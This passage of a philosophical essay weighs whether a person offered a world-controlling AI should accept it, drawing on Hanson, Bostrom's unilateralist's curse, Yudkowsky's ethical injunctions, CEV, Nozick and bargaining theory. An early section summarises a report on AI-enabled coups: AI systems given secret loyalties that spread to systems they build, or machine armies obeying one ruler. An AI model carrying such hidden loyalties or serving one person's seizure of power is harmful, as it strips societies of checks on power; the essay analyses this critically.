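Hanson was willing to grab the ring of power only if he expected to use it better than a rival would, and also believed that the people around the pedestal couldn't make a deal and that one of them was about to grab it. He didn't say that the others would be wrong to treat his grab as an act of war.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described a less dramatic choice of this kind. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, opposes chemical and biological weapons. He is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to a man who will do the research much more enthusiastically. Williams didn't think this settled whether George should take the job, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, rather than what other people do. This seems right about George, whose refusal would speed up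 the research a little. But if the other applicant were going to kill a billion people, few of us would admire George for refusing.

So it matters how likely a dangerous rival is. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how one person or a small group might gain something like the finite version of this power. Anyone trying to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials, and fails if enough of them refuse to help. AI systems could do their jobs. A head of state could replace much of an army with machines that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the systems they help build, until governments and armies depend on systems that share it. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning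 and hacking.

The recipient can't dismiss such a rival as fantasy. But the report recommends making it hard for anybody to seize power this way, for example by checking AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones, so that the institutions can watch each other. The recipient might be able to expose a rival or share the power, and sharing it would be the kind of deal Hanson wanted to rule out first. The report warns about AIs that obey one person, so anybody who took its advice would try to stop the recipient too.

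You may also be wrong to think you would do better than your rivals. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93 per cent of the American students surveyed put themselves in the more skilful half of drivers. People may be no more modest about running the world. Carlsmith describes how a powerful AI could make this worse. Normally you might let Abraham Lincoln be president because he is wiser than you. But if an AI could make either of you as wise as possible, the main difference left between you would be your values, and you would probably prefer your own. Every rival could reason the same way, so they might all try to seize the power, even though each of them would have accepted a deal.

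### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann gets the offer first. She can take the power and make the world she likes best. If she refuses, either she and Ben agree on a shared world, or Ben takes the power for himself. The worlds are worth this much to each of them:

| | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ann's world | 100 | 10 |
| Ben's world | 0 | 60 |
| Shared world | 80 | 80 |

Let p be the chance that refusing leads to the shared world. To Ann, refusing is worth 80p, which is at most 80, and taking the power is worth 100, so she takes it even if she is certain that Ben would share. Ben gets at least 60 if she refuses and only 10 if she accepts, so he always wants her to refuse and would have good reason to treat her acceptance as an act of war.

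Now suppose Ann counts Ben's interests equally with her own and adds the two numbers together. Her world is worth 110 in total. Refusing is worth

160p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 100p,

which is more than 110 if p is greater than 0.5. So she should take the power only if she thinks that she and Ben will probably fail to agree.

Ann may have misjudged how Ben would feel about living in her world. If it is really worth −30 to him, the total falls to 70, and she should refuse whenever p is greater than 0.1. She would have trouble noticing this mistake because she likes that world. Her estimate could also become wrong later, if having power made her care less about him.

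Adding the numbers assumes that a point means the same to Ann as to Ben. If Ben's points count double, Ann's world and Ben's world each total 120, and the shared world totals 240. Ann should then refuse if there is any chance of sharing. There is no agreed way to weigh one person's points against another's, so Ann could easily choose the scale that suits her.

The offer also affects billions of people besides Ann and Ben. Suppose the shared world is worth 80 to each of those other people, and Ann's world and Ben's world are each worth 10. With so many people, Ann's and Ben's scores hardly affect the total, so Ann should refuse even if p is quite small. Fear of Ben can justify taking the power only if his world would be worse for everybody else than hers. If it would be worth −50 to each of them, refusing is worth 80p − 50(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is above about 0.46. The 0 that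 Ben's world is worth to Ann hardly affects this result, though it may be what she thinks about most. Hanson's test, whether he would "do a better job", doesn't specify whose standard he would use.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a real decision with this structure. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an extraordinarily powerful explosion. He thought this was a threat to humanity and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. By then he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United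 States would use the bomb offensively. Ann could make the same mistakes about how dangerous her rival is and what her own side would do.

### When several people could act

Rotblat was probably not the only physicist who could have raised the alarm. Bostrom and colleagues study what happens when several well-meaning people could each do something that affects everyone. Suppose five people could each switch on a machine that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. The chance that all five leave it alone is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that somebody switches it on. With N people who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is

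1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For twenty people, this comes to 88 per cent. None of them needs to be selfish, or even biased. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and he is likely to have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed huge areas of farmland.

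To avoid Austin's mistake, you can ask what you would think of your plan if you learned that everyone else who could carry it out had decided against it. A sensible bidder at an auction does something similar, because the winner has often overestimated what the item is worth. In one version of the model, the true value of a plan and each person's error in judging it both follow the standard bell curve. A person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if they estimate the plan's value to be above 0. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

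The group could also vote. Members could still disagree with the result, but they couldn't act alone. Bostrom and colleagues mention that it might be fairer to give a vote to everyone the plan would affect, which for this offer means everybody.

Their model assumes that a plan is equally good whoever carries it out. This is not true of the offer, since Ann and Ben would make different worlds. The model fits better if you ask whether anyone at all should hold such power. If you are inclined to say yes but others in your position have said no, you should take their answer seriously.

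But refusing achieves little if nobody else becomes more careful. In the first example, the chance that somebody switches on the machine falls only from 41 to 34 per cent if one of the five is certain to refuse. If the offer goes from person to person until someone accepts it, the chance that one of the next fifty people will accept is over 99 per cent. People who worry about the curse therefore have more reason to want a rule that binds everybody than to rely on individual refusals.

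The same reasoning can count against refusing. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. If the machine would do a lot of good and your refusal would destroy it, your refusal could be like hers. If five people must all agree to a good plan, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 41 per cent.

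*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many people have done great good by acting alone. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a general rule of conformity might not have improved history, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that some bias towards acting alone may have been useful.

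A reader commenting on the objection adds that the argument for conformity depends on people sharing the same aims. If the others want to keep people enslaved, Tubman has no reason to treat their disapproval as a sign that she has miscalculated. This is a good reply to anyone who recommends conformity in general. But Schindler and Tubman rescued people from somebody else's power, Petrov declined to pass on an alarm, and none of them was asking to rule everyone.

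Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should send it on for testing even if it might have side effects, because most of the later stages of testing exist to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three groups. Once someone has switched on an AI that nobody can resist, there is no later stage at which to stop it.

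### Rules against your own cleverness

Ann might decide never to take power over other people, however good the argument for doing so seems. This looks irrational, because she would refuse even if the argument were right. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky (2008) defends some rules of this kind. He says that if you find yourself thinking you should rob a few banks for the greater good, you have probably gone wrong somewhere, even if you can't find the mistake.

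He gives two reasons. People run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that a human brain can produce sincere moral arguments for what is really in its owner's interest. And some kinds of action occasionally end in disasters that the person deciding never thought of and so left out of the calculation.

Suppose it would be right to take power in only one case out of a thousand. When it would be right, people see this 90 per cent of the time. When it would be wrong, they persuade themselves that it is right 5 per cent of the time. The chance that someone who has decided to take power is correct is then

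(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who reasons quite well could still do better by following the rule.

Yudkowsky argues that you can't solve this by including these risks in your calculation and then doing whatever comes out best, because the same unreliable mind would do the new calculation. If an AI decided to turn the Earth into paperclips, he would want it to shut down rather than think over whether this was reasonable given the warnings it had received. He has also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always want to be less strict.

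Even so, Yudkowsky isn't sure that any rule should hold whatever happens. During the Second World War, a few Norwegian saboteurs hid on a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A watchman found them and let them stay because they told him they were escaping the Gestapo. They decided not to warn him, and eighteen people died when they sank the ferry. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to criticise the saboteurs.

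One reader pointed out that a rule against doing something "even if it's the right thing to do" is confused, and that Yudkowsky should say "even if you are exceedingly confident" that it is right. That improves the wording without changing the advice. Readers also raised the more serious objection that somebody has to choose the rules. A dictator would benefit if his subjects thought they weren't clever enough to break his rule against questioning him.

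Another reader worried that careful people would keep the rules, careless people would break them, and the careless people would win. This objection matters most for the offer, because if everyone with scruples refuses the machine, it will go to someone without any. Suppose a tyrant is next in line, so that taking the power is right in one case out of five instead of one in a thousand. With the other numbers unchanged, someone who decides to take it would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

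So the rule is much less useful when there really is a dangerous rival. Someone who wants power will easily believe that somebody worse is about to get it, so he should ask people who have nothing to gain from his accepting whether they agree. Hanson planned to look for advice once he had the ring, but he would need this advice before he took it.

### The Gardener

Even if no tyrant takes over, refusing might only delay the loss of everything you care about. Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) argues that when nobody coordinates competition and people can gain power by giving up something valuable, those who give it up will tend to beat those who don't. After enough rounds, little may be left except what helps people win.

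Suppose two cities start out the same size. One spends part of its income on music and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other has no music and grows by 4 per cent. After 500 years, the second city is about 125 times as big as the first (1.04⁵⁰⁰ / 1.03⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 125). It could then buy or conquer the first, leaving almost no music anywhere, even though nobody had wanted to get rid of it.

In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Alexander concludes that the only way out is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", meaning a single authority that nobody can out-compete. He would like humans, or something that respects them, to be that authority, and says he wouldn't object if someone offered him the role. He also acknowledges the danger, writing that with perfect central control "you risk Stalin".

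Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on several unanswered questions. One is how much of a disadvantage good things are, since the city without music might lose its best engineers to the city that has it. Another is whether people, or AI systems cleverer than people, would agree to limit the competition before it went too far. Alexander himself seems to suspect that goodness has some strength of its own. There is no need for a Gardener if the musical city can also grow by 4 per cent, or if both cities sign a treaty to limit the competition.

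Carlsmith also warns against picturing the future only as a contest between agents with different goals. In that picture, a paperclip-making AI that takes over the universe differs from a human who does so only in what it wants, and power is good when people like you have it. Thinking this way makes it easy to forget why so many societies have wanted checks and balances, individual rights and room for people who disagree. They learned to want these partly from rulers who were sure their own goals were good.

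Carlsmith sees a big difference between being willing to accept power that comes without ethical problems and trying to become a dictator. Alexander's remark about the job sounds like mere willingness, and so does accepting an offer you never asked for. But if Kant or Pettit is right, this power does come with an ethical problem, because accepting it wrongs other people even if you did nothing to get it.

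A Gardener might not have to rule by anyone's particular values. To save the music, he could make every city spend the same share of its income on music, or on something else that doesn't help the city grow, and otherwise leave cities alone. But enforcing even a narrow rule on everyone takes enormous power. Yudkowsky has said that preventing a catastrophe from AI might take roughly as much power as destroying all the specialised chips that AI systems run on, though he doesn't recommend destroying them. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do. People would have to trust the Gardener to enforce only his one rule, and they couldn't stop him from going further if nobody could compete with him.

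## Could you take the power without imposing your own values?

A Gardener who enforces one rule still has to choose the rule. A recipient who wanted to save the dying and keep the machine away from worse people, without ruling anyone, would look for a way to accept it and leave the large decisions to others. He could try this in several ways, but each would still require him to decide something.

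### Making no sudden moves

Hanson advised whoever held the ring to think very carefully before doing anything. One reader replied that about 100 people die every minute. At that rate, about 3 million people would die during three weeks of thinking, which is about 30,000 minutes. Reay's figure was 6 million because his calculation works only for a population that has stayed the same size for a long time. The world's population has grown, so an unusually large share of people are young and fewer die each year than his calculation implies.

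The recipient needn't let these people die while he thinks. Another commenter suggested that the AI could keep everyone alive until he decided, but worried that some people would want a choice rather than have survival forced on them. Offering treatment to anyone who wants it would mostly solve this.

Reay recommended taking the smallest step with the lowest risk of making things worse. He would spend the first ten minutes asking the AI how many people care about having a say in the decision, and how much they care. One of his examples of a minimal change was having the AI get rid of all nuclear weapons and prevent anyone from building a hostile AI, though the governments that own those weapons would probably consider this a major change.

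How long should he wait? Reay imagined humanity living on a million planets for a million years, which makes 10¹² planet-years. If a year of thought has a 1 per cent chance of making all of that 1 per cent better, the expected gain is

10¹² × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁸ planet-years,

and the year's delay costs only one planet-year. The other commenter replied that with so much at stake, even a one-in-ten-billion chance of the machine breaking down in the meantime would cost 100 planet-years. That is true, but both sides are multiplying by the same enormous future, so its size hardly matters. The recipient should compare the improvement he expects from more thought, here one part in 10,000, with the chance of losing the machine while he thinks. On these figures, waiting wins by a million to one. If a rival had a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the machine during that year, waiting would lose.

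MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed something like this for humanity as a whole. Their "long reflection" is a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what the best society would be. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, MacAskill treats it as one version of a broader idea, "viatopia", a society on track for a nearly ideal future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. People lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go. A society in a similar position might have wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and debate in which better arguments tend to win.

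The recipient could provide safety and medicine and let everyone else work out what to value. But MacAskill also wants to keep a wide range of futures open, which means stopping people from closing them off. For example, a woman who wanted to travel to another galaxy and claim it for her church would have to wait until everyone else had finished thinking about what to value.

Dai doubts that people can tell which arguments are better. Philosophers who have read the same books on a problem often come to opposite conclusions. If every argument invites five replies, the tenth round of replies contains nearly ten million (5¹⁰ = 9,765,625), so somebody has to judge which are worth following. Dai fears that AI systems will learn to produce convincing philosophy before correct philosophy, because training works best where answers can be checked quickly. He thinks the problem needs a breakthrough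 in understanding how philosophy makes progress that is so convincing that everyone accepts it.

The AI in the offer might be an excellent philosopher, but if it chose which arguments people read, it could steer them as it could steer Ruth.

Waiting makes most sense for decisions like what to do with distant galaxies, where a delay of a thousand years does little harm. It doesn't help with questions that people have to answer in the meantime. If the law lets parents refuse treatment for a sick child today, leaving it alone until the debate is over settles the question in the parents' favor for every child who falls ill before then.

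### A society for everyone who wants one

Perhaps people don't need to agree on how to live. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks you to imagine that you can create any society you like, but that everyone you put in it can leave and create another. If you create one where everybody serves you, the others will soon leave. A society lasts only if none of its members can imagine another that they would prefer and that other people would be willing to stay in. Real people can't create societies by imagining them, so Nozick's practical version is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities. He lists many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and doubts that any one way of life would be best for all of them.

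Scott Alexander described a similar world in "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014). People who dislike their society move to an empty island and start a new one, while a central government stops the islands from attacking or polluting one another and protects everyone's right to leave. In 2008, a reader called PK had suggested that someone with unlimited power could set up a similar system. Each state would have its own constitution, people could live in any state that accepted them, and states would get land and resources in proportion to their population.

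For adults who disagree about religion or how much to work, this seems much better than any single society the recipient could design. He wouldn't have to decide whether monks or ravers live better, since both could have islands.

He would have to decide how to divide the islands, though. Suppose two states start with equal populations, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other doesn't grow. After a century, the growing state has about seven times as many people as the other, so PK's rule gives it about 88 per cent of the land. Fixed borders would protect the smaller state, but a child born in the growing state would get a much smaller share than a child born in the other. So either rule favours some people's views about how many children to have.

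PK's states also choose their members, so the right to leave doesn't guarantee that any other state will let you in. Another reader pointed out that if a state can do nothing worse to a wrongdoer than expel him, he can rob one state and move to the next. States would therefore try to predict who would break their rules, and every state might refuse a man with a bad record. The central government could run an island that accepts everyone, but it would then have to write that island's laws.

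Children don't choose the community they are born into. Nozick thought they would have to learn what other ways of life exist, though he saw that some communities would object. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, because more schooling threatened the community's way of life. Justice Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children. A framework that never overrules parents will leave some adults free to go but unable to live anywhere else. A girl who would like to be an engineer, for example, needs to find that out while she can still learn the mathematics, so giving her a real chance to leave means overruling some parents.

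Some ways of life depend on including people who don't want to take part. Billy Brown complained that giving each individual what he wants would destroy every kind of collectivism and traditionalism. A later commenter answered that anyone who likes queuing for turnips can still queue with others who like it, and that someone who only wants to watch a crowd queue can have convincing imitations of people. This would satisfy a traditionalist who wants to live among other traditionalists, but not one who believes that God requires everybody to obey, because imitations have no souls to save. Nozick called people who would force everyone into one pattern imperialistic utopians, and his framework doesn't let them do it. Most readers will be glad of this, but the recipient who sets up the framework can't claim to be neutral between the imperialists and everyone else.

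### What would everyone want?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would include the imperialists' preferences too, since it acts on what everyone's idealised preferences have in common. Yudkowsky gave the programmers no extra votes because he thought of them as "ordinary shmucks" who happened to build the AI. Someone who merely received it has even less claim to extra votes.

Arbital compares this to fetching juice for two friends when you can carry only one kind. You look for a kind they both like that isn't poisonous. Similarly, nearly everybody would want the AI to stop people from being turned into paperclips, so it should do that, but it should let people choose their own pizza toppings. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would ask for a few new background rules, simple enough for anybody to learn, rather than have the AI manage people's lives. One current background rule is that everyone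 grows old and dies.

Agreement here depends on how strongly people want something, as well as how many want it. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might block a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. Bostrom's parliamentary model is one way to do this. Each side has limited influence and uses more of it on the issues it cares about most. Suppose 100 people have 100 points each. Five vegans each use 60 points to end meat farming, and the other 95 people each use 2 to keep it. The vegans win by 300 to 190, but each has only 40 points left for everything else.

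They might think it unfair to have to give something up for this, since the animals are the ones who suffer. *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* objects to proposals like CEV because they leave out what other sentient creatures want. Arbital replies that if people ought to care about animals, their better-informed selves will. It adds that the extrapolated wishes of a parasitic wasp might be horrible, and that animals can't get angry and withdraw their support from the project.

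That last reason is a poor one if the aim is fairness. It would also justify leaving out babies and tribes who have never heard of AI, but Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless people is something a jerk would do. A comment below the article lists other possible electorates, including everyone who has ever lived and future generations. It also points out that equal votes are an odd way to stop people from fighting over the machine, because they take influence away from nearly everyone who now has a lot of it.

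The people who build the AI may also fear the result. Arbital considers a world where 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would happily create artificial people and mistreat them. It suggests giving the project's contributors a veto. The AI would work out everyone's CEV, then check whether the contributors, with their preferences idealised, would find the result too horrible to allow. If so, it would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' idealised preferences ruled out that result too, the AI would shut down.

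The veto might save the artificial people. But it gives the programmers, who were supposed to have no special standing, the power to block what eight billion others want. A recipient who copied this plan would be the sole contributor. Humanity could then choose any world he didn't find appalling, which would still give him much less control than choosing the world himself.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* lists using just one person's preferences as one way to run CEV, along with working out a separate answer for each person. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that extrapolating his mind alone would give the same result as extrapolating everybody's. He says he would want the AI to consult everyone anyway, and that satisfying his selfish wants would use up almost none of the universe.

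The recipient might predict that using only his own preferences would lead to the same result as using everyone's. He may be right, but the belief is convenient for him. If the results are the same, he loses nothing by using everyone's preferences, and if they differ, the people who would have to live in his world have good reason to object. So however confident he is, his prediction gives him no reason to use only his own preferences.

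### Making a deal

Brian Tomasik criticised the proposal in his essay *CEV* because it might ignore enormous amounts of suffering, but he later became more sympathetic to it. He wrote that cooperation means not getting everything you want so that you don't end up with nothing. That is a good reason for most people to compromise, but the recipient can have everything he wants without compromising, so he needs a different reason.

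Economists have studied what a fair deal would be. In "The Bargaining Problem" (1950), John Nash proposed that two people should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get if the talks failed. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 galaxies and value each galaxy equally. Let a and b be their shares and let d₁ and d₂ be what each gets without a deal. Nash's rule is to maximise

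(a − d₁)(b − d₂), where a + b = 100.

If both get nothing without a deal, they should take 50 each. If Ann would get 40 and Ben 10 without a deal, they should split the remaining 50 equally, so she ends up with 65 and he gets 35. But if Ann has the machine, she can take all 100 without a deal, so d₁ is 100 and d₂ is 0, and Ben has nothing to bargain with.

To bargain with anyone, the recipient therefore has to act as if he didn't have the machine, and decide what would happen without it. If he starts from what people own today, he favours the rich. Giving everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator is dangerous for the reason given in Yudkowsky's note about the 1 per cent who want to create a hell. According to the comment on Arbital's article, even if a dictator didn't want to be a jerk, people could reasonably object whether he shared everything equally or changed nothing.

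Dividing the universe equally at least gives everybody something to trade. Ronald Dworkin imagined a similar case in "What Is Equality? Part 2" (1981). People shipwrecked on a desert island each get the same number of clamshells to bid for everything there. The auction runs until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than their own. A fisherman might end up with a beach and a farmer with a field, and neither has to convince the other that his way of life is better.

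The outcome of a market depends mostly on the share each person starts with. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, one reader suggested that good competition rules and taxes on pollution might be enough to reach an excellent future. Another replied that a perfectly working market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which can be true even in a world with one delighted person and eight billion miserable ones.

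Other things can't go into the auction at all. If you think that no one anywhere should torture animals, owning one eight-billionth of the universe doesn't give you what you want, because your neighbour can torture them on his share. You could pay him not to. But once people will pay to prevent cruelty, threatening it becomes profitable, even for someone who would never otherwise have thought of it. So the recipient would have to forbid some uses of people's shares before anyone started trading.

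### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thinks good law matters more than agreement about values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he describes asking his students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own, while experts at a workshop were happy with powerful robots as long as they had the right values. Hanson compares the choice to moving to another country. You would want useful work, cheap goods and safety from thieves, and you probably wouldn't look up how its people had answered a survey about their values. If robots became far more capable than people, you would be like someone choosing a country to retire to, and would mainly need the robots to respect your property.

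On this view, the recipient should protect people from one another by law and let them want whatever they like. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson adds that humans and robots should live under the same institutions, or at least similar ones. If robots need the courts to settle their own quarrels, they have a reason not to destroy those courts.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why this might hold even if the powerful don't care about the weak. Law works a bit like a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group tries to dominate. To rob a minority, you have to persuade most of the powerful to break that promise, and each one you approach might report you. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting you, your chance of staying hidden is about 90 per cent after approaching two people, but about 8 per cent after approaching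 fifty (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). People also have to wonder whether they will be robbed next. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson says this fear makes the first robbery harder to organise, and that a minority with friends and customers everywhere would hear about the plan early.

None of this restrains the recipient. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that someone more powerful than the rest of the world combined needn't worry about the law. The recipient can keep every law he makes, as the kind master could keep his promises, but nobody could enforce one against him. A comment on Hanson's post makes the related point that a law like this has to include some way of preventing centralised power.

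The recipient would live under the law himself only if he divided the machine's power so that no holder was stronger than all the others combined. Three holders wouldn't be enough, because any two could agree to rob everybody else. A hundred would be safer, especially if they didn't all come from one country or company. But he would still be choosing the holders, or deciding how other people chose them.

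The content of the law matters as much as its stability. Slave states had courts and contracts, and their law protected slaveholders' ownership of people. A law that lets everyone do what they like with what they own has to settle who can be an owner and who can be owned. If conscious computer programs are possible, it has to settle this for them too. Hanson's immigrant can ignore the locals' values because he expects them to count him as a person.

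### Is this just personal rule again?

The recipient would still be choosing among these options according to his own preferences. He might choose the Archipelago because he likes variety, or CEV because he trusts reflection. Hanson made this complaint about CEV in 2008. Letting people vote doesn't avoid this problem, since the recipient has to choose the voting system.

Yudkowsky once wrote on the SL4 mailing list that if the AI works correctly, switching it on is itself an act of humanity's collective volition, not something a separate AI does to humanity. But the recipient switches it on before anyone has worked out what that volition is. By the same reasoning, a priest with a machine that carried out God's will could say that God had switched it on. Even if humanity would have approved, the recipient acted without asking.

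Arbital gives the better answer that whatever you do comes from you, but this doesn't mean you might as well declare yourself God-Emperor. A man who donates a kidney and a man who steals one are both doing what they prefer, but nobody thinks this makes them morally alike.

You can also ask whether the outcome would change if other people wanted something different. If the recipient has everybody singing hymns because he likes hymns, it makes no difference that most people would rather have jazz, but under CEV or in the Archipelago their preference would matter a great deal. A tolerant ruler also responds to other people's wishes, but only while he remains tolerant. Under either procedure, those wishes would still affect the outcome after he changed his mind, provided he could no longer switch it off.

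These options also differ in how acceptable they are to other people, though only by degree. If someone whose values you hate had the machine, you would much rather he used CEV or set up an archipelago than followed his own wishes, and he would say the same about you. Yudkowsky makes roughly this point about Dennis, who calls it fair that he should own the world. Even a completely selfish person who can't get the builders to favor him has reason to want them to ignore people like Dennis. This doesn't give the person who has the machine a selfish reason to share it. The argument is about what he could defend to others, and someone who doesn't care about that will follow his own wishes anyway.

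The recipient could also really ask people, which is better than predicting their answer. But a vote can leave him with more control than he seems to have. Suppose people rank three plans as follows:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 34% | Separate societies | CEV | Equal division |
| 33% | CEV | Equal division | Separate societies |
| 33% | Equal division | Separate societies | CEV |

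About two-thirds prefer separate societies to CEV, two-thirds prefer CEV to equal division, and two-thirds prefer equal division to separate societies. If people vote between two of the plans and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this puzzle in the eighteenth century.

Even here, nearly all the voters may rank all three plans above personal rule by the recipient. If so, personal rule loses under any sensible voting system he might choose. His own preferences would still affect which of the three plans wins, which is a lot of influence for one person but much less than he started with.

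Imposing your own values would matter less if people could change the plan later. Yudkowsky meant CEV to be only a starting point, which could rewrite itself or shut down if that was humanity's volition. He worried about building in rules that are hard to undo, such as requiring a compromise for every change, because removing that rule would also take a compromise. But the AI follows what people would want if they knew more, so a protest by actual people counts only if they would still protest when better informed. If a society could vote to switch the AI off, people's actual wishes would count, though they might vote foolishly.

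Keeping changes reversible can conflict with giving up the power. If the recipient keeps the machine to undo mistakes, he still dominates everyone. If he destroys it, nobody can use it to repair what it did. He could leave the power to undo changes with the people who live with them, but he would then have to trust them not to use it for anything else.

Solon, an Athenian statesman, faced a small version of this problem in about 594 BC, when his city was close to civil war and gave him the authority to rewrite its laws. Some of his friends urged him to make himself tyrant. Instead, he cancelled debts, freed Athenians whose creditors had enslaved them, and wrote new laws. According to Herodotus, the Athenians had sworn to keep those laws for ten years, and Solon spent those years abroad so that nobody could make him repeal any. The laws reflected his own values, but he had to live under them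 when he came back, and other Athenians could argue about them and eventually change them, which they couldn't have done if he had stayed as tyrant.

Solon's leaving didn't protect Athens from tyranny. Peisistratus seized power a few decades later, while Solon was still alive, and the Athenians got rid of Peisistratus's son only in 510 BC, with the help of a Spartan army. If the recipient walks away and leaves the AI intact, whoever takes it next will face no outside power strong enough to remove them.
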